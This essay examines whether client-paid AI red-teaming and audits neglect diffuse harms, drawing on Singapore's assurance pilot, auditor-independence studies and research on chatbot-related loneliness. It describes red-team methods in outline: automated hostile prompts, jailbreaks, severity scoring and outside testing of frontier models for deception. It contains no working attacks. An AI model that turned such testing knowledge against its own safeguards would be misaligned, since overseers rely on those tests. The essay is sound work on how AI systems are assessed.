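# How Client Payment Shapes Which AI Risks Red Teams Report

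## How a paid AI red team assessment works

AI red teaming means trying to make an artificial intelligence system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. The name comes from military war games, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. The term came to AI from cybersecurity, where red teams break into an organisation's computers with its permission. Some AI companies have their own red teams, while others hire outside firms. The company whose system is being tested usually pays the outside firm, an arrangement called a client-paid assessment.

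When a company pays a red team to test its chatbot, the team may look harder for problems that cost the company money, such as leaked customer records, than for harms that may cost it nothing, such as leaving millions of people slightly worse at thinking for themselves. Whether this happens is in dispute, and the evidence is thin because most paid reports stay confidential. The public evidence is mostly guidance documents, a government-backed pilot in Singapore and companies' accounts of their own practice. These sources are fairly good on who is supposed to decide what, but much weaker on what happens inside a private contract.

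### Red teaming, benchmarks and audits

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) defines red teaming as a check, from the attacker's point of view, on how well an organisation's safeguards and responses work. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes a looser everyday usage, in which testers learn what the model is not supposed to do and then prompt it repeatedly, changing tactics, to make it do that. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, explain that Microsoft's red team imitates attackers as well as ordinary users who run into failures by accident, such as a grieving person who asks a chatbot for advice. Each weakness or harm that the testers record is called a finding.

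A benchmark tests every model with the same prompts and scoring criteria. This makes models easy to compare, but a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. Red teaming takes far more human effort and can turn up new kinds. For instance, Microsoft's team wondered whether a persuasive model could run a scam by itself, so it connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration.

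An audit, as used here, checks a system or an organisation against a stated rule. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) complains that people also use the word for much else. Bogen, who started an AI governance lab at a civil society organisation, instead sorts assessments along two dimensions. One runs from open-ended exploration to the measurement of a single number. Early red teaming falls near the exploratory end. The independent bias audits of automated hiring tools required by New York City's Local Law 144 fall near the other end. They produce figures that can be compared across organisations but are poorly suited to spotting a new form of discrimination.

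Bogen also distinguishes assessments by independence, meaning an assessor's freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the assessed company. An outside team under contract is only partly independent, since the contract may limit what it can share and when. Researchers with no contract have the most freedom but often the least access. The common label "third-party evaluation" means only that somebody other than the developer did the work (a developer's own tests are first-party evaluation). It doesn't indicate how independent the assessor was or who paid.

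As CSET points out, red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but not that it has none. A report that lists no weaknesses therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers examined.

### Three kinds of engagement

In a typical engagement, a specialist firm tests a product into which another company has built a large language model (the technology behind chatbots). The best public record comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 testing firms. Seven of the 17 applications went through adversarial red teaming, often alongside other kinds of test. The jobs were small. Many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred test cases.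 Singapore has since made the pilot a standing programme, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

Outside groups may test a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how such groups examined GPT-5 for offensive hacking, help with laboratory work, deception and the ability to act alone for long periods. Some tested versions with fewer safety measures to see what the underlying model could do. OpenAI reserves the term "red teaming" for stress tests of its safeguards and calls the wider activity third-party assessment, but the distinction matters little for who pays and who decides. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists adversarial testing as one of several jobs outsiders may do, along with re-running a developer's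 own tests and providing scarce expertise.

In a compliance audit, a legislature has already decided what the auditor must test. The result is typically a number such as the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a hiring tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. One firm in the Singapore pilot calculated such ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined for a tool that screens job candidates.

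A red team's purpose depends a good deal on who runs it. CSET observes that developers of commercial products may care mainly about product safety, which covers anything from false answers to content that regulations ban. Organisations concerned with national security care more about society-wide harm, and they have driven much of the red teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. CSET adds that a company planning an exercise predicts how its model will affect the world, and that these predictions shape who joins the team and which scenarios the team tries. A company can therefore overlook a harm without acting in bad faith, because it was not looking for that kind of harm.

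### One chatbot, six steps

Changi Airport Group, which runs Singapore's main airport, took part in the pilot. Its chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) published an unusually detailed case study. A volunteer in a government-backed scheme is probably more open than the average client, so the case is better evidence of how the steps of an assessment fit together than of how private clients behave.

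Somebody first has to choose the assessor and pay. The pilot's organisers matched some pairs and let others form by themselves. The airport worked with two firms: PRISM Eval, which automates attacks on chatbots, and Guardrails AI, which simulates ordinary customers. The case study records hours and no fees, so it is no help on the effect of payment. In a normal commercial job the client decides. Under the 2025 edition of the guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, management approves the exercise, and the managers responsible for the AI system allocate the budget and engage any outside firm. The guide also requires the person who plans the attacks to be independent of those managers, which is a slightly awkward thing to ask when they control the money. Buyers can get advice from OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide from a software-security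 organisation that aims to separate serious testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offers. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.)

The next decision is scope, meaning the systems, harms and methods that the contract or instructions commit the testers to cover. Planning for AskMax began from user safety, public trust and the airport's reputation. PRISM Eval's tool could test 17 categories of bad behaviour, and the project prioritised six: misinformation campaigns, manipulation, hate, illegal activities, exploitation and violence. Factual errors needed a different method, so Guardrails AI covered those, along with toxic speech and needless refusals. Across the pilot, each deployer defined the risks that mattered most to it, and a subset of those went forward for testing. The client decides here too, although the range of tests the tester offers shapes the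 choice. A scope that starts from a client's reputation can still include harms to the wider public, as AskMax's did with misinformation campaigns.

The testers had more say over the instructions, which set how to look for failures and what counts as one. PRISM Eval's tool sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to a copy of AskMax, refining them along the way. Guardrails AI generated roughly 100 conversations per topic from the airport's information and scored the replies with three automated judges. It adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until their verdicts matched criteria it had discussed with the airport. The client therefore helped define failure, although the testers chose the attacks. Priorities also changed partway through the Guardrails AI work, after the simulated conversations showed recurring patterns, so the scope of an assessment can change after the contract is signed.

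Each finding then gets a severity rating, which decides its place in the report and how soon anyone fixes it. In PRISM Eval's part, a language model scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The scale measures how badly the chatbot behaved but gives little indication of how much damage would follow. There was no outside standard for how robust a public chatbot should be, so the results were interpreted using internal quality expectations. The Japanese guide explicitly divides the work between the red team, which describes the risk to the system, and the client's managers, who work out the impact on the business.

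Some findings are easier to rate than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers can usually reproduce and explain a conventional security flaw and judge its severity easily. With biased or offensive output, they may not know what caused it or how often it will recur, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. Buyers have some reason to ask how a vendor arrives at its scores. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that OWASP's guide warns against scoring systems that don't explain how severity is calculated.

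In the Japanese procedure, the attack planner drafts a report and reviews it with the system's managers to catch factual errors. The managers then write the final report, which draws on the first, adds the business impact and possible fixes, and goes to senior management if necessary. Senior management may therefore read only the report that the client's staff wrote.

The last step is publication, but most results from chatbot work are not published. One decent reason for secrecy is that attackers could use a list of working attacks, and the Japanese guide advises strict protection of the report. The organisers of the Singapore pilot did not seek access to the test results, and the AskMax case study explains the method at length without giving a failure rate.

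Frontier developers publish more, but they set the terms. OpenAI summarises outside assessments in its system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests and known risks. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and states that no payment depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Several, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after this review. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released treat the assessor's own work product as confidential, though one exempts academic publications based on the publicly available version of a model.

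### Scoping out and softening

A harm can be missing from a final report because the testers looked for it and found nothing, or for two reasons that have more to do with the client. The first is scoping out, where the harm goes untested because the client and tester didn't include it when they settled the scope and instructions. The second is softening, where a finding is reworded, downgraded or withheld during the severity rating or later.

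Excluding a risk from an assessment is often done openly and for defensible reasons. In another case study from the Singapore pilot, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes a staff chatbot that drew only on public documents. The assessment covered the accuracy, robustness and completeness of its answers, because errors in these would have a high impact. It left other risks untested because their assessed impact was low to medium. That may well have been sensible for an internal productivity tool, but a risk with a low impact on the company could have a higher impact on somebody else.

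Softening a finding, such as talking a "high" down to a "medium" to meet a launch date, is harder to tell apart from correcting a tester's mistake. An outsider would need both the draft and the final report to know which had happened. Scoping out a risk leaves no draft to compare, and readers may not notice the omission unless the report lists it. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends that testers name the threat categories they did not test, since "coverage gaps are findings".

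### Sorting harms

Saying that paid assessments favour some harms over others requires sorting the harms first. They can be sorted mainly by who suffers them, whether they fall on a few identifiable people or are spread over many, and whether they arrive in one event or build up.

Client-borne harm falls mainly on the client, as lost reputation, legal liability or lost revenue. Diffuse harm spreads so thinly over many people that no single victim or event stands out. Long-horizon harm appears or accumulates years after release. Societal harm damages institutions, groups or shared conditions, beyond the system's individual users.

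| Harm | Who bears the cost | Concentrated or spread | One event or cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | The people in the data, and the client through claims and lost trust | Concentrated | One event |
| Offensive reply that goes viral | Mainly the client, also the people it insults | Concentrated | One event |
| Skewed hiring advice | Rejected applicants, and the client if the law applies | Spread | Cumulative |
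| Growing dependence on a chatbot | Users; the client may even gain | Spread | Cumulative |
| Job losses | Workers, their towns and public budgets | Heavy for each worker, spread across employers | Cumulative |
| Help with a biological weapon | The public, and the developer through liability and reputation | Many victims, but not thinly spread | One event |

The first two rows are the easy cases. A data leak hurts customers, but it also hurts the client soon afterwards, and on an identifiable date. The harm from an offensive reply falls almost entirely on the client, and companies do plan for it. According to the AI Verify Foundation (2025), Synapxe, which runs a public health chatbot in Singapore, included output that "causes embarrassment to the organisation" among its four priority risks, along with unfairness.

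Nobody can point to the reply that made a user dependent, and a laid-off worker would struggle to trace the loss to one company's model. If client payment does bias assessments, they are likely to neglect dependence and job losses most.

An AI model helping someone build a biological weapon is a societal harm, since most victims would never have used the system. But it would also be a legal and reputational disaster for the model's developer, so the developer has selfish reasons to look for this risk. The Frontier Model Forum uses help with such weapons as its example of the severe harms that developers' safety frameworks address. Counting this risk and job losses together as "societal" could make paid assessments look very attentive to society even if they ignored every slow, diffuse harm. It is more informative to compare risks by whether the harm would also affect the client.

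A law can also turn part of a diffuse harm into a client-borne one. Skewed hiring advice is a diffuse harm because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the pattern. Yet the company behind the candidate-screening tool in the Singapore pilot made unfair bias a priority. The recorded reason is that recruitment laws in many places treat bias as a key concern.

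## The view that client payment narrows which risks are reported

People who think that payment narrows what assessors report would have predicted the screening company's interest in bias. In their view, a company pays to learn about problems that could hurt its own business, so a paid assessment tends to leave out harms that affect only other people.

Three academic papers set out most of the case. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance, food and medicine and draws lessons for AI. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with leaders in AI auditing and a survey of 152 people connected with the field, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 341 academic papers and the public documents of consultancies, law firms, newsrooms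 and campaign groups. The computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote all three, so they are not fully independent of one another. They deal mainly with systems such as hiring tools and social media, and most of the work they draw on predates the commercial red teaming of chatbots. None compares assessments of the same AI system paid for by different parties.

The argument has four steps. The client decides what the assessor will examine. Clients buy information about costs they expect to bear. Assessors want to be hired again. Diffuse harms fall on people outside the contract, so nobody in the negotiation asks about those harms. Each step makes a diffuse harm slightly less likely to reach the report, even if everyone involved is honest.

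### Scope, and what clients pay to know

Raji and colleagues argue that if the audited company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine and has few obligations afterwards, the result may be "functionally indistinguishable" from the company auditing itself. In one of their examples, HireVue, which sells tools for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Another hiring company, Pymetrics, helped to frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and argue that the problem is more serious for frontier models, because evaluating them is expensive and often depends on access that only the developer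 can give.

But an audit without limits is not much use, and somebody has to set them. Raji and colleagues themselves would rather an auditor ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the US Fair Housing Act than ask "Is there bias?" Birhane and colleagues report that critics found ORCAA's audit of HireVue too general to support any specific demand. The client usually knows the system best, so it may make sense for the client to set the limits.

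The reply is that outside rules can narrow the scope instead. Specific standards help to fix the scope in nearly all the established schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed, including those such as organic food labelling, where the audited company still picks and pays the auditor. This is a good reply, but it changes the explanation. If paid inspectors of organic producers work to a federal standard, then AI companies' freedom to set the scope comes at least as much from the lack of a standard as from the payment.

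The claim about what clients want to know has some support. Birhane and colleagues write that auditors under contract typically seek to minimise corporate liability, and list financial and public-relations risk among the motives for consultancy work. However, they based their account of consultancies on the public materials of three firms and found little about the firms' methods. Raji and colleagues write that a company selling policing software naturally thinks first of the police officers who use it, although local residents may have different concerns.

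The most direct testimony comes from interviews by Costanza-Chock and colleagues. Asked about transgender and intersex people, Alex Vaughan, the chief science officer of Pymetrics, said that the company's clients had no legal duty to test for bias against very small groups, and that small samples were a real problem for such tests. Vaughan's answer includes both the payment explanation and its main rival, that some harms are hard to test. Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's chief executive, said that audits would happen only when regulators, lawsuits or reputational risk created enough leverage.

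Some clients are more curious than this suggests. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the audit firm Parity, told the same researchers that companies came to the firm asking "what haven't we thought of?" Facebook engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Birhane and colleagues list voter suppression and hate speech, both societal harms, among the subjects of company-commissioned reports.

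A defender can point out that companies often commissioned those reports because outsiders demanded them, so the client's reputation was at stake. That may well be true, but if every harm a company chooses to examine is afterwards judged damaging to the company, no evidence could count against the premise. To test it, researchers would have to estimate, before looking at the scope, how much each harm would damage the client.

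Learning about a problem can also be expensive for a client. Several people whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed said that companies avoided audits because a known problem could expose them to legal claims or oblige them to fix it. Contrary to the simple argument, a client might therefore leave a harm out of the scope precisely because it would be expensive.

### Repeat business and people outside the contract

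A firm that wants another contract has a reason not to annoy its client. Most of the research on this concerns financial auditing, where accountants check a company's published accounts for investors but the company pays them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites studies showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. It also describes "low-balling", where an auditor offers a cheap first audit in the hope of more profitable work later.

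Assessors also have reputations to protect, and if one approves everything, its approval may eventually become worthless. Moore and colleagues answer that lawsuits and disgrace are distant and uncertain, while losing a client does immediate harm. A large firm may survive losing one account, but the partner in charge of it may fare worse. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality. There seem to be no public figures on how often AI companies drop a testing firm after a harsh report.

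I would not push the comparison with accountants too far.

A company buys a financial audit to reassure outsiders, so it wants a clean result. It often buys a red team exercise to find problems before attackers do, so a firm that finds a serious data leak has probably earned its next contract. Testers who want repeat business would therefore try harder to find harms that fall on the client. They would have less reason to spend time on a harm the client never asked about, or to press a finding that creates work for the client without benefiting it.

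The last step in the argument concerns people with no say in the contract. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, makes a similar complaint that accountants are hired, paid and even fired by the organisations they audit, not by the people they supposedly represent. With AI, those people are harder to identify. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 41% of the auditors who answered the question said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm. Only two respondents linked to documents showing they had done so, although client confidentiality may have stopped others from sharing theirs.

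Journalists and campaign groups audit AI systems for risks to the public without any contract. Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists' audits had more impact than those of any other group they examined. It could be sensible for clients to pay to find their own risks while others look for the public's, but these outside auditors often cannot test a product until after its release.

Birhane and colleagues also concluded that the type of auditor matters less to an audit's impact than factors such as its goal, design and scope. This is consistent with the view that client payment narrows reporting, because a client who pays for an assessment has a say in most of those factors.

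### Pressure and unconscious bias

These incentives could change a report in two ways. The obvious one is that the assessor knowingly gives in when a client tells them to drop a finding or hints that next year's contract depends on a milder rating.

Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors think this is the exception. They were writing after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. They argue that most professionals who slant their conclusions don't realise it, and they call the process "moral seduction". People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and are harder on the evidence against it. They are more willing to approve somebody else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. They also drift towards the views of whoever they answer to.

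Small concessions then add up. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are covering up the past practices together.

Something similar could happen in red teaming. A tester might read the client's draft scope, see nothing wrong with it and never ask what is missing. Another might be unsure whether to rate a biased answer "medium" or "high" and settle on "medium" after several calls with an anxious product manager. Threats of punishment would do little to deter either tester, because neither thinks they are doing anything wrong. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, criticises the habit of treating the problem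 as intentional corruption for much the same reason.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the theory on 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases that accounting rules left unclear and decided whether the company's figures were acceptable. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second group.

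The gap was statistically significant but modest, and the difference on a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, was not significant. Whether the auditors gave their own valuation before or after judging the company's also made no significant difference. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that people are more lenient towards someone else's proposal. However, the client was imaginary and the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias", so the auditors had good reason to be careful.

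In a second experiment, members of the public negotiated the sale of a company as buyers, sellers or advisers to either side. The researchers then asked the advisers for a private, impartial valuation and offered a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed that their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.13 million.

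The researchers also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains and some could earn future business. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations, so taking a side seems to have been enough to influence them.

The experiments suggest that a flat fee, or a promise like OpenAI's that no payment depends on the results, would not remove the bias. They also suggest that the bias comes more from working on a client's behalf than from the money, which is a problem for the payment view. Having a regulator pay might then help only if testers stopped thinking of the company as their client. The experiments had people judge something already in front of them, so extending the result to which harms a tester thinks of looking for is an extrapolation.

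In the accounting debate, a critic named Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it, according to *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006). Bazerman and his colleagues replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Their reply is a judgement about how to act under uncertainty and doesn't establish how large the bias is.

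### Habits inherited from cybersecurity

Part of the narrowing may be older than AI. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, note that traditional cyber red teaming is mainly concerned with economic, reputational and other harm to organisations. This focus suited the job, since a company that hires people to break into its network would suffer much of the damage from a real break-in. Accordingly, the host organisation defines the scope and the outcomes it wants, and the red team prioritises the host's goals.

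Sinha and colleagues advise cyber red teams to estimate the "business or mission value" of what they are protecting before they test an AI system. A user's ability to write a letter without help has no business value to a chatbot company, so a team that followed the advice literally would leave that ability out.

The idea of a threat may have come from cybersecurity too. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that testers tend to picture a malicious person trying to break the system. This can draw attention away from harms that need no attacker, such as a model that marginalises speakers of a dialect. They say that red teaming favours risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. Compliance and controversy both cost clients money, while ease of measurement is part of the rival explanation.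 They base the claim on their review of earlier research, not on their own 22 interviews.

*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, included two participants from firms that test other companies' generative AI. Both described the work as simulating adversaries to detect technical risks. Their description fits the inheritance argument, but two participants are too few to represent the industry.

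Sinha and colleagues do not hold the payment view. They want AI and cyber red teaming to merge, and they recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists if an engagement's goals include social risks, though the host still has to include those risks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the public-interest side of AI red teaming is underdeveloped, yet recommends learning more from cybersecurity's experience of testing and reporting. These positions are compatible because a team can use cybersecurity's methods without adopting its idea of whose losses count.

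The inheritance argument also weakens the link between client payment and narrower reporting, because a charity's red team staffed by former network testers might bring the same habits to a job with no client.

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers illustrate how far a client's priorities could differ from the public's. Suppose a company's AI system serves customers and advises on job applicants, and a red team could report four problems. A problem's public priority is the chance of the harm multiplied by its total cost to everybody. Its client priority is that figure multiplied by the client's share of the cost.

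| Harm | Chance | Total cost | Public priority | Client's share | Client priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 10% | $2m | $200,000 | 90% | $180,000 |
| Viral offensive reply | 20% | $0.5m | $100,000 | 100% | $100,000 |
| Skewed hiring advice | 50% | $4m | $2m | 4% | $80,000 |
| Slow loss of users' skills | 50% | $20m | $10m | 0.5% | $50,000 |

The public would want to hear about the loss of skills first, then the hiring advice, the data leak and the offensive reply. The client would put the leak first, then the offensive reply, the hiring advice and the loss of skills. If the report has room for only two findings, it will cover the leak and the offensive reply. Without anyone lying, the report will then cover $300,000 of the $12.3 million in expected harm, or about 2.4%.

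Now suppose that a court ruling makes the company liable for 40% of the hiring harm instead of 4%. The client priority rises to $800,000, and skewed hiring advice moves from third place to first. The harm to applicants and the difficulty of testing for it do not change. A report with two findings would now cover about 18% of the expected harm, but the loss of skills would still come last.

Delay further lowers the priority of slow harms. Suppose the client's $50,000 cost from lost skills arrives in ten years, and the client discounts future costs by 10% a year. The cost is then worth about $19,000 today. Managers who plan only three years ahead may ignore it. A public body that discounted the full $10 million at 3% a year would still value it at about $7.4 million and rank it first.

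The result depends heavily on the share of each problem's cost that the client bears, which would be hard to measure in practice. Before discounting, the loss of skills would rank above the data leak if the client bore just over 1.8% of the cost of the lost skills. The example also assumes that the four problems are equally easy to find and that the client wants to know about its liabilities. If the company's lawyers preferred not to know, the client could respond to the court ruling by excluding skewed hiring advice from the scope instead of putting it at the top of the list.

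### What the view predicts

One rival view is that diffuse harms go unreported because they are hard to test. Another is that paid assessments can be trusted under the right conditions. People who hold any of these views can explain a report that covers data leaks but omits the slow loss of skills, so such a report does little to show which view is right.

A better test would keep the system and the testing firm the same and change the client. The firm should cover different harms for a regulator or a charity than for the developer if payment matters, but leave the same gaps for every client if the only obstacle is that some harms are hard to test.

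Changes in liability offer another way to test this view. If it is right, clients should start testing for a harm once a law makes them pay for it, even if testing methods haven't improved. The hiring tool in Singapore seems to fit, but hiring rules sometimes also supply a measure, such as the impact ratio, that makes bias easier to test. A new liability with no official measure would be a more informative case.

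Harms that are easy to test for but cost the client little would also help show whether payment or difficulty limits which risks are reported. For example, a tester can fairly easily check whether a customer-service chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a minority dialect. If those customers bring in little revenue and no law protects them, the payment view implies that few clients will ask for this check, whereas it should be common if difficulty is the main obstacle.

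The two explanations may be partly connected. Ziosi and colleagues cite Becerra Sandoval and Jing's argument that developers' control over assessments favours fast, quantitative methods over slower investigations of social effects. If so, some harms stay hard to test partly because clients don't fund the slow work of learning how to test them.

People who trust paid assessments under the right conditions disagree with the payment view mostly about contracts. If the payment view is right, a flat fee and a right to publish should leave much of the gap as long as the client chooses the scope. Changes between draft and final reports should also favour the client more often than not, especially at firms that depend on one or two large customers. If researchers compared drafts with final reports and found as many ratings raised as lowered, that would count strongly against the claim that findings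 are softened, but not against the claim that risks are scoped out.

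## The view that diffuse harms go unreported because they are hard to test

Another explanation for the gap is that diffuse harms are hard to test. A red team usually looks at one system for a few days or weeks, and it needs a failure it can show to others. Job losses, dependence and damage to public debate only show up across many people and years, and all of them have other causes too.

This explanation has a fair amount of merit. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how much AI adds to people's ability to do harm, red team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without testing whether a real user could do anything with it. The reports also rarely include a baseline, such as what the same person could have done with a web search. These weaknesses matter just as much in tests for help with weapons, which developers have selfish reasons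 to take seriously, so a client's indifference can't be the whole explanation.

### An example: loneliness

Suppose a developer gives a red team two weeks to find out whether a general-purpose chatbot makes its users lonelier.

Testers looking for diffuse harms in an AI system would probably start by talking to it. They might ask for a recipe, then for help with a cover letter, and get good answers. If these exchanges do any harm, it is because a user would otherwise have phoned a relative for the recipe, and the transcript doesn't show that. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living with AI Companions* that patterns of use can create risks "even when individual exchanges are not themselves harmful".

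Testers could look for warning signs instead. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues mention chatbots that flirt, or that carry on after the user has rejected them. A tester may be able to reproduce this behaviour in an afternoon and rate its severity. This is worth doing, but a chatbot that never flirts could still leave its users with less human company.

Testers need real users to observe the harm itself, and those users need time to change their habits. The testers also need a comparison, because if heavy users turn out to be lonelier, the chatbot may have made them so, or lonely people may use chatbots more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, cites studies suggesting that people's existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier AI use.

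Deciding at random who uses the chatbot would deal with that problem, but a small average effect takes a lot of people to detect. For a simple comparison of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a common measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 needs about 1,570 people in each group. Measuring everyone several times brings the number down, though probably not to anything a small firm could recruit and follow in a fortnight.

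Even a large experiment might not produce a finding about the client. People may use several AI assistants, as well as social media, so a study could show that AI assistants make people lonelier without showing that the client's does.

### Studies that could detect it

Usage data are the quickest source of evidence on diffuse harms. Bengio and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is more than a million people. But nobody can tell from a count whether the chatbot caused the attachment, and only OpenAI has the full logs.

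A panel survey asks the same people the same questions at intervals. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with the chatbots at the second survey tended to report lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which seemed to explain much of the link.

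The associations were small. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so it is unclear which change came first. Nearly 63% of the original group did not return, mostly because they had stopped using the recruitment site, and the most intensive users were less likely to come back. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully recover the missing people's answers.

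An experiment can get closer to the cause by taking AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the group with the longer break, and that group was still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said they took their questions to relatives or colleagues during the break.

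I would treat the size of the effect as a rough estimate. The researchers had planned for an effect three times as large, and about 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the other group. The longer break had no significant effect on mood or on broader well-being.

Still, the experiment weakens the claim that a paid assessment cannot test for such harms. Each participant took part for about five weeks, including the follow-up. Paying every participant in full at the published rates would have cost about $40,000, excluding recruitment and staff. A large developer could easily afford that. The harder constraint is that an unreleased product has no established users. The method requires people who already rely on AI, and the effect was larger among those who had held their accounts for longer.

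A staggered rollout would avoid part of this problem and could also tie the effect to one company's product. For example, a developer could give its chatbot a memory of past conversations for a random half of users in January and for the rest in July. Until July, the second group serves as the comparison. If the average loneliness score rises from 40 to 43 in the first group and from 40 to 41 in the second, the estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 points. An outside tester could run this study only with the client's cooperation.

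### Jobs and skills

Job losses are harder to study because researchers can't withhold AI from a random half of the economy. Bengio and colleagues describe national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Most of this research relies on estimates of which jobs AI could affect, since data on who uses it at work are scarce. Economists with national employment data disagree, so a red team with access to one model has little chance of settling the question.

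Loss of skill looks easier to measure, since researchers can test the same people twice. In one clinical study cited by Bengio and colleagues, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after they began using it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over those months could explain some of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the skill would keep declining or return with practice. Bengio and colleagues see the same difficulty across research on human autonomy, which has few long-term studies and where a temporary adjustment to a new tool can look like lasting damage.

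### Missing tests

Testers on a short contract can't invent a new research method for each client, so they depend on existing tests. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations that researchers and companies had published by December 2023. The team worked at Google DeepMind, itself an AI developer. The results are now dated, but they show which tests were available when commercial red teaming of chatbots was starting.

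The review found three gaps. Most evaluations covered only text, while four covered audio and none covered video. Some kinds of harm had very few evaluations, particularly malicious use, damage to people's autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Most evaluations examined a model's output in isolation, and few examined how people used the system or how it affected society.

Coverage could be thin even where there were many evaluations. Of the 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic output, 23% measured bias by how two genders were associated with occupations. Rauh and colleagues trace this to tests that other researchers had built for a narrower task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers in a hurry reused these tests because they were available, and they became the standard measure of a very broad problem.

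The review included academic work, so the gaps were not limited to assessments that a client had paid for, which favours the measurement explanation. But some of the missing tests don't look especially difficult. Researchers had already documented that speech recognition works worse for some dialects, yet Rauh and colleagues found no tool to check whether AI-generated speech had a similar problem. They also thought that evaluators could study wider effects with established methods, such as long-term studies and economic impact assessments, if they had the money and staff.

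*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* puts more of the blame on how the practice developed. In it, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and that AI companies have narrowed it to a search for flaws in individual models they have already built. They want red teams to ask at the outset whether a problem needs AI at all, and to examine "second-order effects", such as changes in users' behaviour and in the workforce, by studying realistic use over time.

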